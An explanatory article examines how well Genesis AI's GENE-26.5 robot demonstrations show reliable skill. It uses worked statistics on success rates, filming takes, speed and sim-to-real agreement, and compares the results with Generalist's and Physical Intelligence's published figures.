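Genesis AI measures zero-shot performance, but in simulation. Its models attempted a range of tasks built from common skills, with varied lighting, backgrounds, objects and instructions. Each data point covers 200 set-ups and more than 150 hours of robot time. Models with more pre-training data did better. This is encouraging for the company's approach, but the text of the post describes only the trend, not how often the best model succeeded at unfamiliar tasks.

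Genesis AI also said that GENE-26.5 can run a range of robots, including other companies' machines, according to Dawn's *French startup unveils AI model for robots, human-like hand* (2026). The clips don't test this either, because they all show the same hardware platform.

Sergey Levine of the University of California, Berkeley, illustrated the gap between a demonstration and a general skill for Ars Technica by asking whether a robot that can pour a glass of wine can pour from any bottle into any glass, anywhere. Levine co-founded Physical Intelligence, which competes with Genesis AI, but his question applies equally to his own company's videos. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, added that people who see a humanlike robot dance assume it can do whatever a human dancer can. Humanlike hands probably have the same effect. A person who can crack an egg with one hand can almost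 certainly wash up afterwards, but a robot that can crack the egg may not be able to.

### What happened off camera

At least one of the tasks took place on home ground. Dawn printed a picture of the robot pouring a smoothie, with a caption that places it at the company's facility in San Carlos. The same picture accompanies Marchandon and Lo Nostro (2026), in *French startup bets on non-humanoid design in crowded AI robot race*, where the caption gives the date as 21 April, about two weeks before the release. (It may show a different run from the one in the video.)

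Patel recommends asking whether a robot is working somewhere new or repeating a task in the place where it learned it. Genesis AI doesn't say where it made its robot recordings, but it probably made them in its own facilities. If so, the robot may have had the same worktop, lamps and camera positions during filming as in training. Cooking the same recipe in an unfamiliar kitchen would be a much harder test.

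Genesis AI describes the cooking as a four-minute task, which suggests one continuous run, but it doesn't say that the clip is uncut. A change of camera angle may be harmless, or it may hide a mistake and a restart. In NYU Tandon's *Elon Musk's humanoid robot*, the roboticist Ludovic Righetti complained that most shots in a Tesla video lasted two or three seconds. He said that if no single shot shows a whole task, it usually suggests that the robot isn't doing the task well, and that scientific papers always require uncut footage.

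Even an uncut clip may be the best of many takes. eWeek describes the success rates for the egg and the tomato transfer as rates "during filming". If that is accurate, the team filmed some failed attempts. Under the rough assumptions used earlier for the cooking task, 4 to 14% of runs would have no failed step, so the team would need 7 to 25 takes on average to get a clean one. At four minutes each, that is about 30 to 100 minutes of filming, plus the time to clean up and lay out new ingredients. The team could therefore record a flawless video in a day or two even if the robot usually makes a mistake somewhere.

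### Video speed, movement speed and useful output

A video at 1x speed shows the robot's real pace, which Genesis AI put at about 60 to 70% of a person's, Notebookcheck reported. Playback speed and speed relative to a person are easy to confuse. Ars Technica, for instance, explains that a robot in a video running at twice normal speed could be taking twice as long as a human. The robot actually takes twice as long as the video, which may be more or less than twice the time a human would need.

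For the four-minute cooking run, the calculation is

$$4 \times 0.6 = 2.4 \text{ minutes}, \qquad 4 \times 0.7 = 2.8 \text{ minutes}$$

so a person would finish in roughly two and a half minutes. Put the other way, the robot takes 43 to 67% longer.

This treats the company's figure as the speed of the whole task, as Particle.news does, but Notebookcheck uses it to describe how fast the robot moves. If the egg spends one of the four minutes setting in the pan, a person with faster hands can't shorten that minute and would need 2.8 to 3.1 minutes in total. The robot's total time would then be closer to a person's than its movement speed suggests. Pauses have the opposite effect. If the robot stood still for half a minute when a person would keep working, the person would need only 2.1 to 2.5 minutes. Genesis AI has not said what it timed, or whether it compared the robot with a professional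 or a home cook.

A customer would care more about how much finished work the robot produces, and failures reduce that further. Suppose a person does a one-minute job 60 times an hour without a mistake. A robot working at 65% of that speed takes 92 seconds per attempt. Suppose also that after each failure the robot waits two minutes while someone clears up. The number of good results per hour is then

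$$N = \frac{3600\,p}{T/s + (1-p)\,c}$$

where *p* is the success rate, *T* the person's time in seconds, *s* the robot's relative speed and *c* the clearing-up time in seconds.

| Success rate | Good results per hour | Compared with the person |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 39 | 65% |
| 99% | 38 | 64% |
| 90% | 31 | 52% |
| 55% | 14 | 23% |

At a 90% success rate, the robot produces about half as much as the person. At 55%, which is in the range Zhou gave for the egg, it produces less than a quarter, though its hands move just as fast.

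A robot can make up for some of this by working longer hours. At 31 good results an hour, it would produce about 620 in a 20-hour day, compared with 480 from a person in an eight-hour shift. But it would also fail three or four times an hour, so someone would have to stay nearby all night. Its output also depends on how long it can run before it needs repair or adjustment. In June, eWeek listed full-shift uptime among the details that Genesis AI had not yet disclosed for Eno.

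### Were the videos real?

According to Notebookcheck, many Reddit users were impressed, but some doubted that the scenes were authentic. The article doesn't give their reasons.

Some robot videos are fake. In *Google DeepMind Partner Posts Video of Fake Humanoid Robot*, Tangermann describes a clip from the company Qualia in which a robot-like figure turns off a light, and recalls that Tesla introduced its humanoid robot in 2021 with an actor in a bodysuit. Genesis AI has also given viewers reason to doubt whether footage is real. In the June talk, the speaker showed what looked like footage of the company's Paris office, then told the audience that they were now looking at a simulation.

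The company does not seem to have answered the doubts directly. Notebookcheck reports no reply, and Fox News interviewed Gervet but doesn't raise the subject. The closest thing to an answer is the repeated statement that the robots ran autonomously at normal speed.

Other robot makers have done more to show that their footage is real. In December 2025, viewers suspected that a martial-arts video from the Chinese company EngineAI was computer-generated, although it was labelled as free of computer graphics and not sped up. EngineAI released behind-the-scenes footage the next day (Thao, 2025, *Chinese humanoid robot’s martial-arts demo sparks skepticism*). VnExpress' *‘It is fake’* describes a similar dispute, in which the head of the American company Figure pointed to odd reflections in UBTECH's video of marching robots. UBTECH insisted that the footage was real and later published an unedited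 drone video.

Raw footage from a fixed camera, with a clock in view, would resolve most doubts about editing and playback speed and make computer graphics harder to hide. A live run with eggs brought by the audience would be stronger evidence, because the company couldn't choose its best take. Neither would rule out a hidden operator, because a person in the next room can send a robot the same commands as a trained model, as the LocoPilot system showed. To rule out an operator, an outside observer would need to inspect the control computer and everything connected to it.

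No such check of the May tasks is publicly known. The June talk used recorded clips. Vivian Sun told Tech Edition that she was "just stunned" to see the robot work "in reality", but she is a vice president of the company. AI Brief's *Genesis AI argues useful robots do not need to look human* (2026) reports that Business Insider got an early look at Eno, but doesn't mention a reporter watching any of the May tasks. The caption in Marchandon and Lo Nostro's article identifies the smoothie picture as a handout from Genesis AI, though Dawn credits it only to Reuters, which might suggest that a news photographer was in the room.

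Outright fakery still seems unlikely, because a company inventing its results would have little reason to admit that its robot is slower than a person and fails with nearly half the eggs. The investors whose $500 million Dina reported in November presumably also saw the robots work, though they haven't published what they saw. Selective filming is a more realistic worry, which Genesis AI could address by releasing its unused takes.

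## How reliable the skills are, and what has been shown since

A video of one successful attempt proves that this robot, with this software, can crack an egg. Such evidence is particularly useful for a job like taping cables, which none of the cable-handling robots described above had attempted.

It is not enough to show how often the robot succeeds, because Genesis AI has not said how many takes it filmed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the team films *n* attempts, the chance of getting at least one good take is

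$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The table shows how many takes a team needs for a 90% chance of at least one success.

| Success rate | Takes needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 45 |
| 20% | 11 |
| 55% | 3 |
| 95% | 1 |

The published clip could look the same in every row. For a short skill like the straw flip, even 45 takes would fit into an afternoon.

Knowing that the team had filmed a single take would help only a little in judging reliability. A robot that succeeds 5% of the time would still get its first take right once in 20, so one success makes a very low rate unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

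### What 20 attempts can show

Suppose engineers let the robot crack 20 eggs and it opens 11 of them properly. The measured success rate is 55%, in the middle of the range that Zhou gave for this step. But 20 is a small sample, and another 20 eggs might give nine successes or 14. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 out of 100 such experiments. One common version, the Wilson interval, is

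$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *p̂* is the measured rate, *n* the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96. For 11 successes in 20 attempts it runs from 34% to 74%. The result is therefore compatible with a robot that ruins two eggs in three and with one that ruins only one in four.

| Successes | Measured rate | 95% interval |
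|---|---|---|
| 11 of 20 | 55% | 34–74% |
| 55 of 100 | 55% | 45–64% |
| 110 of 200 | 55% | 48–62% |
| 550 of 1,000 | 55% | 52–58% |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many attempts. If Zhou's "50 to 60%" were such an interval, it would imply a test of roughly 380 eggs. He was more likely giving a rough impression or the range of results from different days.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and made under the same conditions. If the robot cracks all 20 eggs on one worktop under one lamp, the interval applies only to that setup, and the rate in a customer's kitchen could fall outside it.

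### Genesis AI's wider tests

Genesis AI has tested its models much more widely than the nine clips suggest, mostly in its simulator, Genesis World. Each data point in the simulated zero-shot test described earlier covers 200 set-ups and more than 150 hours of robot time. The company estimates that the whole comparison would have taken people 2,700 hours to run on real robots, so it contains at most 18 data points.

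150 hours across 200 set-ups is 45 minutes per set-up, so each set-up must have included many attempts. If each attempt took one minute, a data point would contain about 9,000 attempts and have a sampling error of about one percentage point. The uncertainty is larger than that because attempts within one set-up resemble each other. In the worst case, every attempt in a set-up ends the same way, so the effective sample size is 200 and the error is about seven points.

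More pre-training data improved the results both in this test and in the one on real robots, where engineers fine-tuned models with 20 to 30 minutes of data per task. But the text of the technical post gives no absolute success rate for either test. Success could have risen from 80 to 90%, which would make a robot usable for a customer, or from 10 to 20%, which hardly would. For the May demonstrations, the only public success rates are those Zhou gave for the cooking steps.

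The company also measured how closely its models could predict recorded movements, and larger models made smaller errors. Engineers call this an open-loop test, because the model's predictions don't affect its next input. In a closed-loop test, the model controls a real or simulated robot, so its errors affect the inputs it gets later. A model can predict each recorded movement well and still fail in a closed loop, because a small error can put the hand in a position that isn't in the recordings.

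### How well the simulator matches the real robot

A simulated success rate is useful only if it predicts the real one. Genesis AI promised in the technical post to publish evidence that its simulated rates do, and published it three weeks later, on 27 May, in *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics* (2026).

The company took three models of different sizes and designs, chose 14 tasks, and ran them both in the simulator and on real robots, with 200 attempts per task. It then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of results. If *sᵢ* is a simulated result, *qᵢ* the matching real one, and a bar marks an average, the correlation is

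$$r=\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(q_i-\bar q)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2\,\sum_i (q_i-\bar q)^2}}$$

A correlation of 1 means that the simulated and real results lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Genesis AI got 0.90, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 0.93. A straight-line prediction from the simulator's results therefore accounts for about 81% of the variation in the real results (the square of the correlation), or about 55% at the lower end of the interval.

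This is a good result, but a high correlation does not mean the simulated and real success rates are equal. If a simulator gave 80, 60 and 40% for three tasks and the real robot managed 40, 30 and 20%, the correlation would be 1. Some of the agreement may also come from differences in task difficulty. Picking up a block is easier than closing a zip, both in simulation and on the real robot, so results that include easy and hard tasks will tend to correlate even if the simulator is poor at distinguishing one model from another.

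The second measure in the post, mean maximum rank violation, deals with this problem more directly. It finds the pairs of models that the simulator puts in the wrong order, takes each model's largest real difference in performance within those pairs, and averages these differences over all the models. Suppose three models really succeed 50, 60 and 62% of the time, and the simulator gives them 55, 70 and 68%. It has swapped the last two, which are only two points apart, so the score is (0 + 0.02 + 0.02) / 3, or about 0.013. Genesis AI reports 0.017. Its simulator seems to have mainly misranked models that performed about equally well, so picking the wrong one would make little difference to performance.

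The company could test its models in simulation with some confidence because it kept simulated data out of their training. A model trained in the test simulator could score well by learning the simulator's quirks. To find the remaining differences between simulation and reality, engineers ran the simulator and a real robot side by side from the same starting position. They could feed the model camera images from one and joint positions from the other, and see which swap made the simulated and real movements diverge.

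The practical gain is speed. A typical evaluation covers hundreds of tasks with hundreds of attempts each. By the company's estimate, this would take one operator and one robot more than 200 hours, while the simulator finishes in under half an hour. It also produces exactly the same result every time, which makes it easier to find out whether a change to the model helped. (Repeating an identical run adds no new evidence about the success rate, though. For that, the engineers have to vary the set-up.)

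The comparison also weakens one piece of evidence from the earlier post. Open-loop scores did not reflect the differences in how well the three models performed on real robots, so a larger model's smaller prediction error is a poor guide to whether it will handle objects more reliably.

The post's text doesn't name the 14 tasks, so it is unclear whether they included any of the May demonstrations. Good agreement on rigid objects would not guarantee the same for a tomato, and the company's own researchers later found only a moderate match for adhesive tape. The text also leaves out the real success rates, which would tell readers much more than a clip, since 200 real attempts at a task are enough to estimate its success rate to within about seven percentage points.

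### GEN-1 and its 99%

Other companies did publish success rates in 2026. One was Generalist, which has more than 500,000 hours of data from wearable devices. In April, its *GEN-1* reported that a new model had an average success rate of 99% on tasks where its predecessor, GEN-0, managed 64%. Engineers used about an hour of robot data for each task, roughly the upper limit Genesis AI gives for most difficult skills.

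Generalist showed six tasks and published success rates for three of them.

| Task | Run without intervention | GEN-1 | GEN-0 | No pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | More than 200 times | 99% | 50% | 2% |
| Folding boxes | 200 times | 99% | 81% | 13% |
| Packing phones | 100 times | 99% | 62% | 42% |
| Folding T-shirts | 86 times | | | |
| Packing blocks | 1,800 times | | | |
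| Sorting car parts into kits | One hour | | | |

The headline figure of 99% seems to be based on three tasks, which involve vacuums, boxes and phones. These are the tasks with published rates, and their averages match the 64% average for GEN-0 and the 19% that Generalist gives for models without pre-training.

The long runs are much better evidence than a single clip, because a team can't easily get one by luck. A robot that succeeded 90% of the time would fold 86 shirts in a row about once in 8,600 tries. At 99%, it would have a 13% chance of 200 successes in a row and almost no chance of 1,800. It would have to succeed 99.96% of the time to have an even chance of packing 1,800 blocks without a failure.

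The 1,800 repetitions may include some imperfect results, however. Generalist counts repetitions "without intervention", meaning that nobody had to step in. A robot needs no intervention if it drops a block and picks it up again, or if it folds a shirt badly and reaches for the next. The count is still a fair measure of how long the robot can work alone. Generalist gives the run lengths but not the number of attempts behind the 99% figures.

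The company calls the tasks simple, says that some others it tried did not reach 99%, and adds that some jobs would need an even higher rate or more speed. An egg is probably harder to handle than a cardboard box. Nobody has shown GEN-1 making an omelette, so the two sets of figures are not evidence that it could make one more reliably than GENE-26.5.

In August Generalist pursued a different goal, close to Genesis AI's hope of putting a robot to work without preparation. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that receives a 3-to-12-second recording of somebody doing a task once, then tries the task itself without further training. Over ten short tasks, including opening jars and taking money out of a wallet, it succeeded 59% of the time on average. With five minutes of data per task and a brief round of training, the average rose to 83%. Generalist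 therefore reported success rates of 59%, 83% and 99% within five months, depending mostly on the tasks and on how much preparation the robot had.

### π0.7 and tasks the robot had not seen

*π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a model from Physical Intelligence that controls robots with simple two-finger grippers. They wanted one model to do many jobs without being fine-tuned for each. Roboticists usually fine-tune a model for each job, as Genesis AI did for its clips. The model makes espresso, folds laundry, peels vegetables and slices a courgette, all tasks that were in its general training data.

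On tasks from the training data, the model often succeeds more than 90% of the time. On new tasks, or familiar ones on a robot that has never done them, the rate drops to between 60 and 80%. The researchers admit that it is hard to tell what is new to such a model, because its training data is so large that it may include a similar movement under another name.

They tested one such case with particular care. The model had learned to fold shirts on a light two-armed robot, and the researchers ran it on a much larger and heavier one for which they had no folding data at all. It succeeded 80% of the time. They then asked ten experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with the big robot, to do it by teleoperation. Each had three tries and no practice, and together they succeeded 80.6% of the time. (No whole number of successes in 30 tries gives 80.6%, but 25 in 31 does, so there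 may have been an extra try.)

In this comparison, the model coped with an unfamiliar robot about as well as people did on their first attempts. This doesn't mean the model folds shirts as well as people do, because the operators would presumably have improved with practice and would certainly have done better with their own hands. The sample is also small, so a rate of 24 in 30 has a 95% interval of 63 to 90%, even without accounting for the same ten people having made all the attempts.

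For longer new tasks, such as putting a sweet potato into an air fryer, a person first talked the robot through the job one step at a time. The researchers then trained a second model on those spoken instructions to take the person's place. The robot did about as well with this model as with the person. Ai and colleagues report the two results separately, so readers can see how much help the robot had. Genesis AI has not reported separate results like these for the omelette or the smoothie.

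### Why the percentages do not form a ranking

In the survey of robot hands, Pei warns against ranking numbers like these, which would put GEN-1 at the top and the egg at the bottom. Pei points out that researchers count different things, and that if they don't report the number of trials, nobody can work it out from a headline score.

The choice of what to count matters a great deal. Imagine a robot with a job of four steps, each of which succeeds 90% of the time. Its makers could truthfully publish any of these figures:

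| What they count | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs with all four steps right | 66% |
| Average share of the job done before the first failure | 77% |
| Individual steps | 90% |
| Jobs completed when the robot may retry each step once | 96% |

Ai and colleagues report a success rate for some tasks. For others they report "task progress", which gives points for completing parts of the task. Slicing the courgette is worth three points: one for picking up the knife correctly, one for cutting the courgette all the way into thin, even slices, and one for putting the knife back. A robot that did the first and last steps but failed to cut the courgette properly would score 67% for task progress, with a success rate of zero.

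Zhou's figures are for single steps, and it is unclear whether they include retries. Generalist's are for whole jobs, but its robot folds a box in about 12 seconds, while the omelette takes four minutes. Preparation also differs, from an hour of robot data to a single demonstration, and each company picked tasks that suited its hardware. A fair ranking would need the same objects, time limit, scoring rule and number of attempts for every robot, and preferably an independent tester.

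Comparisons within each report are more informative. GEN-0 and GEN-1 folded boxes under the same conditions, so the rise from 81% to 99% reflects a real difference between the models. Genesis AI's finding about pre-training data also comes from a comparison within one report, but it would be more useful if it included the numbers.

### Eno

Genesis AI launched Eno, its first complete robot, in June 2026. Eno has two arms, a rotating wheeled base and no head. According to Genesis AI's *Meet Eno*, the arms sit on a tower of jointed panels that can change its height and reach and fold down for storage.

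Eno's hands are the company's own and probably a different model from those in the May videos, so the success rates from May may not apply to it. Better hands could raise those rates, but new hands also change how the robot grips and how quickly it responds. Engineers would normally have to record new data on Eno and measure the rates again.

After showing separate tasks in May, the company said in June, according to The Robot Report, that Eno could take a general goal, remember what it had done, and plan and carry out a whole workflow, such as keeping a production line stocked or getting a building ready for the next shift. Such work lasts hours and involves hundreds of steps, so it depends even more on reliability than cooking does.

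On its product page, *Eno*, Genesis AI describes the robot as if it were already at work, saying it "operates reliably across factories, laboratories, hospitals, and homes". On the same page, the company invites customers to join a waiting list and says it plans to begin "targeted customer deployments by the end of 2026". That plan is a better guide to how far the robot had got.

### Customers and money

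In June, Robotics and Automation News (2026) listed laboratories among the first planned customers, alongside manufacturers and logistics companies. Hotels and hospitals were to follow, then homes and outdoor work. By November the emphasis had moved away from laboratories. Dina reported that the new money would pay for building and deploying robots "starting in factories and warehouses", and the brief summary of the plan no longer included laboratories.

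This may be only a matter of emphasis, since starting in factories doesn't rule out laboratories later. But the two markets have different requirements. A research laboratory changes its work often and usually has somebody nearby to help. A factory repeats the same job all day, so the robot is easier to train, but the customer is much harder to satisfy. At one job a minute for 20 hours a day, a robot does 1,200 jobs. A 99% success rate means 12 failures a day, and 99.9% means about one. Warehouse picking robots already work at that level, and handling phones and boxes, as in Generalist's tests, is closer to this kind of work than making an omelette is.

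Khosla Ventures, Premji Invest and Eclipse led the $500 million round that Genesis AI announced on 17 November, which valued the company at $3.5 billion. The investment arms of Nvidia, AMD and Samsung also took part. The company plans to spend the money on deployment, making more robots, collecting more data and training its models, as EconoTimes' *Genesis AI Raises $500 Million to Expand Its Robot Business* (2026) also reports. Dina also quoted Zhou as saying that the company was working towards a robot "that works reliably in the real world, day after day". In May he had described robots as already able to work reliably, so the later wording is more modest and probably more accurate.

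By then the company had a small number of complete robots on trial with customers. LG CNS, the information technology arm of the South Korean LG group, is one of the companies working with it. 서 (2026), in *삼성이 투자하고 LG가 키운다…피지컬 AI 유망주에 동반 러브콜*, reported on 26 November that LG CNS was moving to bring the robots into commercial use, starting with manufacturing and logistics sites.

Genesis AI does not seem to have published measured results from any customer's site. It doesn't seem to have released a numbered successor to GENE-26.5 either, although it named the model after its date because it expected regular updates. In its material on Eno, it calls the model just GENE, so outsiders can't tell whether the robots on trial run the May version or a newer one.

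A trial could produce useful figures in five hours, at a job a minute. If a robot completes about 300 jobs in a row without a failure, its success rate is very probably above 99%, because a robot at exactly 99% would manage such a run only one time in 20. Pei recommends that researchers also record damage, the force the hand used, and how often a person had to step in. A factory manager would want those numbers too, because a failure that stops the production line for an hour matters more than one where the robot drops a part and carries on.
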